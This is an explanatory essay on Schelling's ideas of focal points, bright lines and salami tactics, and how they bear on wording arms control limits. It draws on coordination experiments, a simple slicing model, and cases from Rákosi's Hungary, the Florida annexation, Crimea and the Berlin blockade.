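# Focal points, bright lines and salami tactics in arms control definitions

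## What are focal points, bright lines and salami tactics?

The drafter of an arms control treaty can usually word a limit in one of two ways. A qualitative limit allows "none" of a kind of act or object, such as explosions or weapons of a certain type. A numerical threshold allows "no more than N", where N is a point on a scale that the parties know how to measure.

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who wrote on nuclear strategy during the Cold War, thought the difference between "none" and "no more than N" does much to determine whether a limit survives, even though "none" is just N set at zero. He argued that rivals can recognise a limit on a kind of act without discussing it, and that they have trouble weakening it in small steps.

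The best-known "none" rules come from two nuclear treaties. One is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which forbids the spread of nuclear weapons. Article I bars the five recognised nuclear powers from passing "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices" to anyone (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*). The other members promise not to acquire any, so even one bomb would break the treaty.

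The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, open for signature since 1996, forbids its members to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" and sets no numerical threshold (*Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, 2026). The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states have all ratified it, according to *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a summary by CTBTO, the Vienna body building the treaty's monitoring system. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, listed the United States, Russia and China among the countries refusing to ratify it.

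Numerical thresholds need a scale, such as explosive yield, uranium enrichment or training compute. Explosive yield is the energy a detonation releases, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons, or 15,000 tonnes of TNT, and in 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their underground tests at 150 kilotons. Uranium enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that most readily sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent uranium-235, most power reactors use uranium with 3 to 5 per cent, and bomb designers want around 90 per cent. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train an AI model, and a law could attach duties to any model trained with more than, say, 10^25 FLOP.

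### Focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) began with a problem without conflict, in which two people want to make the same choice, do not care which choice it is, and cannot communicate. He tried a series of such puzzles on what he called an unscientific sample, about forty people for most of the questions. In the most famous one, two people have to meet in New York City on a given day, but neither has been told where or at what hour. More than half of the respondents chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. In another, each player names heads or tails, and both win a prize if they agree; 36 people chose heads and 6 chose tails.

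| Task | Most common answer | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | Heads | 36 of 42 |
| Choose a meeting place in New York | Grand Central information booth | More than half |
| Choose the hour of the meeting | Noon | Nearly all |
| Tick one square in a grid of sixteen | Upper left corner | 24 of 41 |
| Divide $100 into two piles | $50 and $50 | 36 of 41 |
| Write any positive number | 1 | Two-fifths |
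| Name an amount of money | $1,000,000 | 12 of 41 |

Two players choosing heads or tails at random would agree half the time. Two people picked from Schelling's sample would have agreed about three times in four. On the grid of squares, where random choices would match one time in sixteen, they would have agreed at least one time in three.

In these puzzles, each person's choice depends on what they expect the other to choose, which depends in turn on what the other expects of them, and so on without end. Guessing what the other person likes therefore doesn't help. People who are trying to match each other's choices can instead pick an option that stands out from the alternatives, if each expects the others to find it obvious too. Such an option is called a focal point, and the quality of standing out in this way is called salience.

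Which option is salient depends on who is choosing. Schelling's respondents to the New York question were in New Haven, Connecticut, whose trains run into Grand Central, and he suspected that this had shaped the answer. He remarked that people lost on a circular plain may well walk to its centre, but only a mathematician would expect to meet a partner at the centre of gravity of an irregular one. An option also stands out much more if it is the only one of its kind. On one of his maps, which showed one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads each picked a different one.

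Negotiating states want different outcomes, so Schelling's more relevant puzzles are those in which the players' interests conflict. In one, three players called A, B and C each write the three letters in some order. If the lists agree, the player whose letter comes first gets $3, the second $2 and the third $1. Although ABC gave C the smallest prize, 14 of the 16 C players wrote it. In the coin puzzle, when heads paid one player $3 and the other $2, and tails reversed the prizes, 16 of the 22 players whom heads favoured chose it, as did 15 of the 22 whom tails favoured. A random pair with one player from each group would have agreed about 58 per cent of the time, down from 75 per cent when the prizes were equal. The samples were tiny and the stakes trivial, but the direction of the results is what one would expect. Conflicting interests weaken a focal point, but they weaken a strong convention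 like alphabetical order less than a mild preference for heads.

Game theorists explain focal points using Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, where no player gains by changing only their own choice. Many games have several. Anything in the players' shared culture, history or surroundings that draws attention to one equilibrium can lead everyone to expect it, which makes it rational to play along. Myerson (2009) defines this as the focal point effect in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*.

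One of Myerson's examples resembles arms control more than the meeting in New York does, because the players can profit from cheating. They play two rounds, and in each round a player is either friendly or aggressive.

- In the first round, two friendly players get 3 each. A player who turns aggressive against a friendly partner gets 5 and leaves the partner with 0.
- In the second round, two friendly players get 5 each and two aggressive players get 2 each.

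If both players follow the rule "be friendly until someone is aggressive, and aggressive after that", a player who cheats in the first round gains 5 − 3 = 2 but loses 5 − 2 = 3 in the second, so neither cheats. The rule works only if both agree on what counts as aggression. In the example, moves are already labelled friendly or aggressive, but between governments somebody has to draw that line, and the arrangement is much more likely to hold if each government would have drawn it in the same place.

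### Bright lines, thresholds and red lines

A bright line is a limit so clear that both sides can tell at once whether an act crosses it. This requires clear wording, but clear wording may not be enough. "No nuclear explosion" is about as plain as treaty language gets, and a test the size of the Hiroshima bomb would leave nobody in doubt. But the test ban's monitoring network can detect explosions only from about 500 tonnes of TNT upwards, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima yield, according to a statement by the organisation's head, Robert Floyd, in *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*. Below that size, the ban still applies, but other states may not be able to tell whether someone has broken it.

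Numerical thresholds have a different weakness, because they can be precise without being salient. Schelling gives the example of a car salesman who works out his rock-bottom price as $2,507.63. The figure is unambiguous, but it practically invites the buyer to ask for $2,500, because nothing about it explains why the haggling should stop there and not seven dollars lower. A precise threshold lets the parties determine which side of it they are on, but they are more likely to expect it to stay put if it is also salient. Some numbers are salient, as the even split of the $100 shows, so if a drafter must use a number, some are better choices than others.

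A red line is a limit that someone has declared must not be crossed. A declaration is enough to create one, and the person making it may prefer to keep the exact limit vague. In the 1950s the United States had committed itself to defending Formosa, now usually called Taiwan, where the Chinese Nationalists had set up their government after losing the civil war. The Nationalists also held Quemoy, a small island just off the Communist mainland. As Schelling recounts in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), President Eisenhower and his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, announced that an attack on Quemoy might or might not bring an American response, depending on whether they took it to be part of an assault on Formosa itself. Washington intended Beijing to know that a line existed without knowing in advance whether an attack on Quemoy would cross it.

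### Salami tactics

An opponent can exploit a limit whose edge is uncertain. Salami tactics do this through repeated small steps, each too small to be worth resisting. Schelling was sure that a child had invented them, and *The Art of Commitment* illustrates them with a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank and puts his bare feet under, which is not yet being "in". If the parent lets that pass, he stands up, since no more of him is wet than before. He then wades about at the same depth, and later goes a little deeper, arguing that it averages out because he keeps walking back and forth. Before long he is swimming, and the parent is calling to him not to go out of sight.

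The parent in this story had set a "none" rule. Without ever challenging the rule itself, the child exploited the word "in", which nobody had defined precisely. At every stage, the parent had to decide whether another inch of wet leg was worth an argument. So a qualitative limit does not offer protection by itself if its key word is vague.

*Salami Tactics*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, proposes a narrower definition for dealings between states: the repeated use of limited faits accomplis to gain influence at an adversary's expense without provoking major retaliation. A fait accompli is a change that one side makes without the other's consent, leaving the other to accept it or take on the burden and danger of undoing it. Under this definition, salami tactics are a policy and need not succeed. A government that tries to take one slice, intending to take another, is already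 using them, even if resistance to the first prevents a second.

The term "salami tactics" comes from Hungary, where Mátyás Rákosi led the Communist Party after the Second World War. In February 1952 he explained to a party training course how the Communists had taken power. At the elections of November 1945 they had won 17 per cent of the vote, against 56 per cent for the Smallholders' Party, which drew on the peasantry and the small-town middle class. The following March, backed by a mass demonstration, the Communists and their allies forced the Smallholders to expel 21 of their own deputies. Further expulsions followed, one by one and in small groups, until the majority party began to fall apart. The English version of the speech in *How we took over Hungary* reads, "This work we called 'Salami Tactics'" (Rákosi, 1952). Because he was looking back over six years, the speech is weak evidence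 of when anyone first used the phrase, and *Salami Tactics* traces it only to the late 1940s.

The meaning of the phrase shifted a little in retelling. In the speech, the salami was a rival party and the slices were its members. Rákosi described separately how the Communists had raised their economic demands in stages, starting with modest ones so that their opponents would not join forces. They asked for state control of the banks before they asked to nationalise the largest ones, and they spread the takeover of industry over four or five phases. TIME combined the two ideas when it reported his account to American readers, and attributed to him the phrase "demanding a little more each day, like cutting up a salami". That looser version is much closer to Schelling's example of the child in the water.

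Slicing does not explain the whole result. Rákosi called the Soviet victory the decisive precondition, and Soviet troops were still in the country while the Smallholders were giving way. The Communists also made no attempt to take over one institution, the State Security Authority, gradually. Rákosi told his audience that it had been "firmly in our hands from the first day".

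## Why did Schelling think that limits must be qualitative?

Salami tactics work best when nothing marks where the slicing should stop. Schelling argued in "Nuclear Weapons and Limited War", an appendix to *The Strategy of Conflict*, that only some kinds of limit could mark such a point. By the late 1950s engineers had built nuclear weapons small enough for ground troops to use with modest equipment, as well as nuclear depth charges and nuclear rockets for air combat. Some people concluded that a small, accurate nuclear weapon was just another form of artillery, and that using one need not disturb the other limits on a war. Schelling agreed that the technical difference between small nuclear weapons and conventional ones had almost gone, but he thought this was irrelevant to limits, because enemies do not find a common stopping place by comparing weapons effects.

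### The argument of Appendix A

The argument has four premises:

1. Enemies in a limited war share an interest in some limit, because without one they may destroy each other.
2. They mostly find limits without discussing them, by manoeuvring and watching how the other side responds.
3. A limit found this way must be one that each side expects the other to see.
4. On a continuous scale of yields, distances or rates of use, no point stands out enough for both sides to expect it.

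Schelling concluded that limits of this sort "have to be qualitative and discrete, rather than quantitative and continuous".

The premise that enemies share some interests is the least controversial. Their interests conflict completely only in a war of extermination. In any lesser war, both sides may prefer stopping somewhere to not stopping at all, even though each wants the stopping place to favour itself.

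A border can serve as such a limit even without much physical basis. The terrain a hundred miles north of the Soviet-Iranian border was much like the terrain a hundred miles south. But if Western troops had crossed the border, there would have been no obvious place further in for both sides to expect the advance to end. If Moscow had let the crossing pass, it would have conceded that Soviet territory was open to a gradually expanding war. It therefore had reason to respond far more strongly than the lost ground alone would justify, and Western commanders had reason to expect that. Myerson draws a similar lesson from Schelling's example of an army retreating towards a river. The river is the only line to which the army can retreat without leading everyone to expect it to retreat further.

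Schelling found comparable lines in the kinds of help governments gave their allies. The United States had supplied equipment but no manpower for the war in Indochina, and had given Greek troops equipment, leadership and advice but no combat units. Schelling defended these distinctions by arguing that tradition matters in limiting war, even if an economist could object that equipment and soldiers are substitutes, so enough of one amounts to the other.

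Schelling thought that a limit has force because each side believes the other will treat it as a limit. A river or a difference in weapon type helps their expectations converge, but "the authority is in the expectations themselves". Building smaller bombs therefore cannot by itself abolish the limit. If anything, he thought versatile bombs made intermediate limits less plausible, because they filled in the gaps between one use and the next.

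Governments can strengthen or erode a limit through what they say and do. Schelling suggested that a government wanting the freedom to use nuclear weapons might set off "nuclear dynamite" in earth-moving projects to remove some of the weapons' symbolic significance. He thought a government that valued the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons should favour suspending nuclear tests, and that even a long discussion of a suspension would probably strengthen the distinction.

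A limit is also stronger when neither side is confident of finding another stopping place, because breaking it is then dangerous for both. Schelling wanted any breach to be overt and dramatic, so that whoever committed it would have to accept that danger openly.

### The matching exercise

Schelling proposed a game to give words like "obvious" a testable meaning. Several people, separately and without prior arrangement, each write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons. They may restrict the size of the weapons, the targets, who may use them, how often, or anything else. They may also write "no limits at all" or "no nuclear weapons at all". They win a prize only if everyone writes the same limit, so a wise limit that nobody else proposes wins nothing.

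Schelling predicted that people who wrote simple, qualitative limits could find partners, and that others would find few or none. He gave no results. He thought the exercise would show only that some limits are easier than others to agree on without talking, and could not prove which limits would hold in a war.

Arithmetic shows how much salience could matter. If two players each pick at random from ten limits that look alike, they match with probability 10 × (1/10)² = 10 per cent. With a hundred limits, that falls to 1 per cent. Now suppose that one limit is salient and each player picks it with probability 0.8, so that both pick it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent. They may also match on one of the other limits, which adds at most 4 percentage points. Adding ninety limits that aren't salient would barely change this result, so salience helps most on a finely divided scale.

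The argument depends heavily on the figure of 0.8, though. In Schelling's own puzzles, only 40 per cent of people wrote "1" when they had to match on any positive number, and at that rate both players would pick the salient option just 16 per cent of the time. A second salient option can also make agreement much less likely. If half the players wrote "no nuclear weapons" and 30 per cent wrote "no limits at all", both simple, obvious answers that Schelling's rules allowed, a pair would agree on one or the other only 34 per cent of the time.

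Later experiments supported the underlying idea. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, studied games in which players gain only by giving the same answer. The American Economic Association's *Can Schelling's focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017) describes the design. When asked to name a year or an English city, some participants gave the first answer that came to mind, and many named their year of birth or their home town. Others earned money if they matched an anonymous partner, and most of them chose 1990, then the current year, and London. So the players in the matching game looked for an answer that a stranger would also expect, rather than just reporting what was most prominent in their own minds.

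### Some numbers are salient too

Schelling's claim that no point on a scale stands out is too strong, and he partly conceded this. He wrote that even a parallel of latitude, which is a number on a continuous scale, may serve where nothing better is available. The 38th parallel follows no natural feature of Korea, but everyone already knew it as a line because the United States and the Soviet Union had divided the country there in 1945.

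Some numbers are much better focal points than others. Gächter, Starmer and colleagues (2021), in *Social closeness can help, harm and be irrelevant in solving pure coordination*, ran matching games with 308 Swiss Army officer candidates, who could win 30 francs each time they gave the same answer as a partner. Among candidates in the first intake whose partners were strangers, two people picked at random would have matched about 8 per cent of the time on "any positive number", 24 per cent on a year and 46 per cent on a Swiss town. The most common answers were 7, 2016 and Bern. Years are numbers too, and 2016, which was the current year, drew 48 per cent of the answers to its question, compared with 22 per cent for 7.

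Players can make different choices when more than one number seems natural. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) describes a 1992 card game in which Mehta, Starmer and Sugden dealt two players four cards each from a set of four aces and four twos. The four aces were worth £10, and the players could share the money only if their demands totalled no more than £10. When each player held two aces, 95 per cent demanded £5. When one player held three aces and the other held one, only about half of each group demanded £5. A third of the players with one ace asked for £2.50, in proportion to their holding. Only 12 per cent of those with three aces asked for the corresponding £7.50, while 24 per cent asked for £6, a round number between the equal and proportional shares.

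Even equality can be consistent with more than one number. In another experiment that Isoni and colleagues review, two players divided 100 points. Each point gave its holder a one per cent chance of winning a prize, and the two players' prizes differed in value. Players who knew only their own prize commonly split the points 50:50. When both knew both prizes, they often gave more points to the player with the smaller prize, so that their expected winnings were equal. Similarly, two governments could accept parity in principle and still disagree over whether to count warheads or megatons.

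So the more basic contrast is between salient and arbitrary limits, and some qualitative limits are not salient enough. Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, gave students three names and paid them $5 if they chose the same one as a partner. Two names were always American presidents and the third was a Chinese city, so the city was the only option of its kind. The experimenters varied how famous the names were, and told a separate group to look for the odd one out. Partners choosing at random would match 33 per cent of the time.

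| Options | Chose the city when trying to match | Chance that two players match | Chose the city when looking for the odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan, Pierce, Tianjin | 64% | 47% | 87% |
| Buchanan, Pierce, Shanghai | 74% | 58% | 94% |
| Lincoln, Washington, Shanghai | 38% | 33% | 92% |
| Lincoln, Washington, Tianjin | 22% | 34% | 80% |

Nearly everyone could spot the difference in kind when told to look for it. Players used it to coordinate when the presidents were obscure, but mostly ignored it when the presidents were famous. A qualitative limit may likewise be ignored if there are other well-known options.

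Different populations may also coordinate in different ways. Gneezy and Rottenstreich cite work by Bardsley and colleagues, who showed Dutch players a list of four European capitals plus Mannheim, and English players a similar list of four capitals plus Calais. Among the Dutch players, 44 per cent chose Mannheim, the odd one out, while 61 per cent of the English players chose Paris. Both strategies worked fairly well within each group, but a Dutch player and an English player given the same list could each have reasoned sensibly and chosen different cities.

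Schelling's rule still holds as a rule of thumb. A number generally needs something outside the scale to make it salient, such as the calendar, an earlier border or the idea of an equal share. Roundness helps only a little, because other round numbers are close by. A government that finds 100 kilotons too low can propose 150 or 200 without seeming arbitrary. Zero is a stronger limit, because any increase changes "none" to "some".

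### When the two sides want different limits

Schelling's coin puzzle had already suggested that players match less often when each has a different favourite. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, tested how much conflict of interest a focal point can withstand. According to the instructions in the *Web Appendix to "The Power of Focal Points is Limited"*, each student played anonymously with a classmate, and both chose X or Y. In the basic version, they got $5 each if they matched and nothing otherwise. In the other versions, matching on X paid one player a little more, and matching on Y paid the other more.

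With equal payoffs, 76 per cent chose X, so two random players would have matched 64 per cent of the time. When each letter paid one player ten cents more than the other, the rate fell to 38 per cent, which is worse than tossing coins. It was 46 per cent when the difference was $1 and 47 per cent when it was $5. At these larger differences, most players chose the letter that paid them more. At ten cents, players who would earn more from X were less likely to choose it than players who would earn less, which also led to mismatches.

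Parravano and Poulsen (2015) repeated the games with payoffs ranging from a tenth of the original amounts to three times as much. Higher stakes improved matching when the payoffs were equal but made no difference when they were unequal. The stakes in a nuclear crisis are far higher than fifteen dollars, but the result doesn't support the idea that governments would coordinate on a focal point just because they have so much to lose.

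The letters X and Y mean very little, however, and a more natural cue remains more effective. In a 2013 experiment that Isoni and colleagues summarise, two players each had a base on a grid and claimed discs worth money. If both claimed the same disc, neither got anything. On some boards one disc lay near each base, and on others the layout favoured no particular division. The table gives the share of the available money that the two players could expect to collect in total.

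| Values of the two discs | One disc near each base | Neutral layout |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84% | 47% |
| 6 and 5 | 65% | 49% |
| 8 and 3 | 51% | 46% |
| 10 and 1 | 37% | 35% |

A disc's nearness did not affect the rules, but it helped players avoid collisions until the values became very unequal. Borders and rivers are probably more like nearby discs than like the letter X, because people already associate them with ownership.

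Conflicts of interest hinder coordination more than inequality alone does. The same research group devised a game about two spouses choosing between two pizza restaurants, in which one spouse enjoys the evening more wherever they meet. Players in this game matched more often than players who each had a different favourite, even when the payoffs were as unequal as 17 to 4, but less often than players with equal payoffs. A limit that favours one state may therefore work if the plausible alternatives favour that state just as much. Governments are more likely to have trouble agreeing when each prefers a different limit.

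Hiding the other player's payoffs did not help either. In *Focal Points and Payoff Information* (2019), Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues showed some players only their own disc values, so these players could not tell whether their interests conflicted. They claimed the nearby disc less often than players who knew there was a conflict. Teams of two chose the focal option more often than individuals did, especially when the payoffs differed only slightly. This is more encouraging for governments, since they decide in groups.

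A salient limit can also fail because both sides like it less than the alternatives. The Swiss officer candidates had to pick the same slice of a pie diagram with one white slice out of three. With equal payoffs, strangers would have matched 52 per cent of the time. When Gächter and colleagues made the white slice pay less, the rate dropped to 35 per cent or below, roughly what random choice would give. The lower payoff drew players away from the white slice, but they had no other obvious slice to agree on.

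Schelling had noticed a related problem in real negotiations. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) argued that a narrow measure tends to favour one side, whereas the advantages in a larger package are more likely to cancel out. His example was nuclear testing, where Americans disagreed more about a ban on small tests than about a ban on tests of every size. This gives a second argument for broad prohibitions, separate from salience, because covering the whole range may reduce the conflict of interest that disrupts focal points in laboratory experiments.

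### Does the argument carry over to treaties?

Appendix A is about enemies who cannot easily talk. Treaty delegations can talk for years and write down any number they like, so they don't need a focal point to agree on a limit. Similarly, two people trying to meet in New York don't need Grand Central Station as a focal point if they can phone each other.

Schelling argued that open bargaining eventually becomes tacit. If talks have a fixed deadline, each side must make a final decision just before it, with no time for another reply. If both sides know which outcome would be salient at that moment, they can expect it from the start, and that expectation shapes everything they say earlier.

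In a 2014 experiment, players divided discs on the same sort of grid, but had 90 seconds to make and withdraw claims on a shared screen. According to Isoni and colleagues, the players cared mostly about leaving no money unclaimed, then about keeping the shares as equal as possible. The position of the discs affected only who got the larger share when an equal split was impossible. In one lopsided layout, the favoured player earned 10 per cent more on average over 72 matches, the American Economic Association reported. Many games became standoffs that ended when one player gave way just before time ran out, so Schelling was right that the last moment is important. But he seems to have overestimated how much an arbitrary cue would affect the outcome once people could talk.

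Talking can also create a focal point where none existed. In a 1993 experiment by Cooper and colleagues, two players had to make matching choices but preferred different outcomes. They reached the first player's preferred outcome in 19 per cent of cases without communication, and in 96 per cent when the first player could send a non-binding message. In the same way, a mediator or an accepted draft text might make an otherwise arbitrary number stand out, and Myerson lists mediation among the sources of focal points in open bargaining. But only one player could send a message in that version of the game, whereas two governments can each announce a different limit, which may just restate their disagreement.

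The tacit argument therefore applies only weakly to how negotiators choose a limit, but better to what happens after they sign. In *Reciprocal Measures*, Schelling wrote that the main sanction behind an arms control agreement is the expectation that each side will abstain only if the other does. He pointed to the pause in nuclear testing then under way, which governments had reached without detailed negotiations or a signed document. Each would probably resume testing if the other did. Nobody can force a great power to obey a treaty, so a signed agreement depends on much the same expectation. Negotiators can agree on an arbitrary number because the text records it. Their successors may find that number harder to defend when a party proposes to move it, or comes so close to it that the other side must decide whether to object.

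Schelling described a drawback of salience in the same essay. Whether a weapon makes war more or less likely often depends on technical details, and limits that reflected those details would need equally fine distinctions. Reconnaissance satellites might give a defender warning or help an attacker choose targets. Governments might ban very accurate missile guidance because it favours the attacker, then discover that mobile missiles, which are hard to destroy in a surprise attack, depended on it. Schelling expected new evidence to overturn such judgements quickly, perhaps before the parties finished negotiating. A simple ban is easier to recognise but harder to change, even when both sides later have good reason to change it.

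## How do small steps defeat a limit?

Officials who inherit a treaty are more likely to see a rival commit a minor breach than abandon the treaty, and they have to decide whether the breach is worth a quarrel. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling explained why they often let it pass, and how a series of such decisions can end the limit altogether.

### Probes and precedents

Schelling thought that most commitments are ambiguous in their details. Governments sometimes want this, as Washington did over Quemoy, but more often they can't define a commitment exactly. A country that has promised to defend its border will not go to war the first time a few drunken soldiers stumble across it. It will ignore some trespassing, and even it may not know how much.

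Responding to a small breach can also be more trouble than it is worth. Schelling pointed out that even people who guard their legal rights jealously will overlook one, because going to court costs more. A challenger can take advantage of this with a probe it can disown, such as stopping a convoy or flying a plane over the border. If the other side protests, the challenger blames a navigational error or an officer who acted without orders, and both sides avoid a confrontation. If nobody protests, the challenger repeats the probe on a larger scale and can cite the first one as a precedent.

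A successful step makes the defender's next task harder. Before it, the defender could wait for the challenger to make the dangerous move. Now the defender has to make the challenger go back, which means acting first, setting a deadline and saying how far back is enough. Schelling coined "compellence" for this, to distinguish it from deterrence. A government that accepted five breaches and objects to the sixth must also explain why the sixth is different.

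### A model of slicing

A simple model with invented figures shows how each decision to let a step pass can look reasonable when the overall result is bad. A challenger wants something whose complete loss would cost the defender 100, and takes it in slices worth 5 each. The defender can respond at any point. A response costs 40 and stops the current slice and all later ones. Let p be the defender's estimate of the probability that the encroachment will otherwise run to the end. The defender responds if

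5 + p × (remaining loss) > 40

where the remaining loss is everything after the current slice, or 95 when the challenger takes the first one.

Suppose the limit is an arbitrary number, and the defender estimates p at 0.1 when the challenger first exceeds it. Responding would save 5 + 0.1 × 95 = 14.5, far less than 40, so the defender does nothing. If the limit were a bright line, p might be 0.8. Responding would then save 5 + 0.8 × 95 = 81, more than 40, so the defender would respond.

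| Slices already tolerated | Lost so far | Saved by responding if p = 0.1 | Saved by responding if p = 0.8 | Value of p at which responding breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 14.5 | 81 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 20 | 12.5 | 65 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 40 | 10.5 | 49 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 60 | 8.5 | 33 | 1.00 |

After the defender has tolerated twelve slices, the remaining eight are worth only 40 in total. The defender would lose as much by responding, so a response is not justified even if the defender is certain that the other slices will be taken. The defender therefore ends up losing all 100, when responding at the start would have limited the loss to 40.

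The model requires p to be much higher at a bright line than at an arbitrary number. One reason it might be is that a state can drift past an arbitrary number through carelessness or for some limited purpose, but is less likely to cross a bright line for either reason. This difference would have to be very large to account for the whole rise in p. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, a defender who starts at 0.1 should move to 0.8 only if a state with unlimited aims is 36 times as likely to cross the line as a state without them. Schelling's argument about borders gives another reason, which does not depend on inferring the challenger's aims. If neither side can see another stopping place beyond the line, both should expect the steps to continue.

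### What if the defender learns?

The model assumes that every response works, causes the defender the same loss, and neither starts a wider war nor destroys the treaty. It also compares responding now only with never responding. A real defender can wait and see, and this will often seem sensible because one more slice means a loss of only 5.

The most important simplification is that p stays the same from one slice to the next. If p were fixed at 0.1, the challenger would not need thin slices, because it could take the whole 100 in three slices of 33, 33 and 34 without ever making a response worthwhile. In practice, thin slices are useful because large ones reveal more about the challenger's aims.

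Now suppose that p starts at 0.1 and rises by a fixed amount each time the defender tolerates a slice.

- If p rises by 0.05 per slice, the defender never responds and loses everything. Its suspicion grows, but the amount left to save shrinks too quickly.
- If p rises by 0.07 per slice, the defender responds to the eighth slice, having lost 35.
- If p rises by 0.10 per slice, it responds to the fifth, having lost 20.

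A small difference in how quickly the defender learns can therefore decide whether it ever acts. This explains why a challenger would disown its probes, leave long gaps between them and offer an innocent explanation for each.

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the American law professor Eugene Volokh described several ways one step can lead to another, some of which don't require an opponent who plans the sequence. For example, a city might install street cameras without facial recognition. Once it has paid for the cameras, adding the recognition software is cheap, so voters who would have rejected the whole system at its full price may support the addition. Volokh also argued that people often take the fact that something is legal as evidence that it is acceptable.

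Both mechanisms could affect arms limits. A small permitted programme keeps laboratories, staff and suppliers in place, which makes a larger one cheaper to start, and officials who have lived with the small programme for years may come to find it normal. So a rival may eventually go further even if the defender is right that it has no plan to do so.

### Conditions that favour the tactic

In *Salami Tactics*, the political scientist Richard Maass built a formal model of a similar choice. The defender accepts a step when it would lose more by retaliating than it could expect to save in present and future influence. Unlike the slice model, Maass's model includes the chance that a response fails. If a response at the bright line works only half the time, it saves 40.5 on average instead of 81, barely enough to make up for what the defender loses by responding.

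Maass derived five conditions that favour salami tactics and illustrated them with the American acquisition of Florida from Spain. In 1810 President James Madison annexed the district around Baton Rouge after a local revolt that his agent had encouraged. American forces took Mobile in 1813, and General Andrew Jackson overran most of the remaining Spanish forts in 1818. Spain signed a treaty ceding all of Florida the next year.

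| Condition | How it applied in Florida | Maass's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation would be costly | Spain was fighting rebellions across its American empire and could not afford another war | Prepare cheaper responses, including non-military ones |
| The defender probably can't reverse the step | By 1818 Spain held one fort, at St Augustine | Detect moves early and slow them down |
| The step itself is cheap | Madison relied on a few agents, local rebels and frontier militias | Put visible defences in place beforehand |
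| The defender does not fear further steps | Madison blamed private adventurers, and President Monroe said that Jackson had exceeded his orders | Watch for patterns, and keep domestic support for resisting them |
| The challenger expects further gains | Madison told his agents to start in West Florida and then move east | Signal clearly and consistently that later steps will meet resistance |

Maass found the same conditions two centuries later in Russia's moves against Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. In Georgia, Russian troops moved border fences forward at night. The cases show how the conditions can work together, but not how often challengers succeed when the conditions hold, because Maass chose cases that suited the model.

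The annexation of Crimea also shows the limits of punishment. Moscow probably expected sanctions and went ahead anyway. By the end of 2015 Russia's prime minister put their cost at more than $100 billion, and Russia still held the peninsula. In Maass's model, a challenger may accept a penalty if it values the gain highly and does not expect anyone to reverse it. Maass called international law's prohibition on conquest a useful focal point, but it did not stop Russia from annexing Crimea or Iraq from invading Kuwait in 1990.

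### Faits accomplis and grey areas

In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, Altman (2015) described an international crisis as a contest over red lines. The defender draws them to deter faits accomplis, and the challenger looks for ways to gain ground without crossing them. Altman argued that a line is especially vulnerable if it is arbitrary (nothing sets it apart from neighbouring lines), imprecise (no one can say where it runs), incomplete (it leaves a way round) or unverifiable (the challenger can cross it unseen). The slice model deals with an arbitrary line, and Schelling's child exploited an imprecise one.

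One of Altman's case studies is the Berlin blockade of 1948–49. The Soviet Union cut the land routes to the western sectors of the city without opening fire. The Western powers then supplied the city by air, so the Soviets had to either shoot down transport planes or let them through. Each side tried to make the other choose between giving way and using force.

Altman also collected data on land seized by fait accompli since 1918. Two-thirds of these seizures targeted a geographical grey area, either an island awkwardly placed between two countries or an ambiguous stretch of border. This figure would be more informative alongside a count of the grey areas that nobody seized, but grey areas surely make up much less than two-thirds of the world's frontiers. Maass cites another of Altman's findings, that since the First World War states have won territory by fait accompli about nine times as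 often as by threat.

Altman's latest book uses data on 175 attempted conquests between 1918 and 2024, according to the publisher's description in Agenda Bookshop's *Taking Territory*. Large conquests have become less common since 1945, but small seizures have continued, according to the summary of the book in the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026). Before 1945 challengers often started a war and then tried to occupy a large territory, whereas now they more often seize a small area and then try to avoid a war.

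However, these data mostly cover single steps, which are not necessarily part of a salami tactic. Jackson's *Grappling with the Fait Accompli* (2016) distinguished gradual faits accomplis, such as North Korea's repeated small-scale violence against the South, from decisive ones, such as Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal in 1956. Since 1918, states have rarely made repeated peacetime seizures from the same neighbour. The few examples include Germany in the 1930s, the border dispute between India and China around 1960, and the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea.

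If most small seizures do not lead to more, a defender may be correct to estimate a probability (p) of only 0.1 that a given seizure will lead to others. It will then be right to tolerate most small steps, but will sometimes suffer a heavy loss when one of them begins a series. We can't tell from the record on territorial seizures how often this happens with arms limits, because a state can repeat a small breach more easily than it can seize another island.

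### Automatic penalties

The defender in the model is vulnerable because it makes a new decision about every slice. An automatic penalty removes that decision. Schelling's usual image for this was the trip-wire, a device or deployment that triggers a response when someone crosses the line.

A leader cannot make a threat automatic just by saying that it is. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, "Our rockets will fly automatically." Schelling doubted that the United States could rely on similar displays, because the Soviets would expect the Americans to think again and give them one more chance. He wanted governments to arrange matters so that they could not easily back out. The Western garrison in Berlin did this better than a speech could, because attacking the city would have meant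 attacking the troops.

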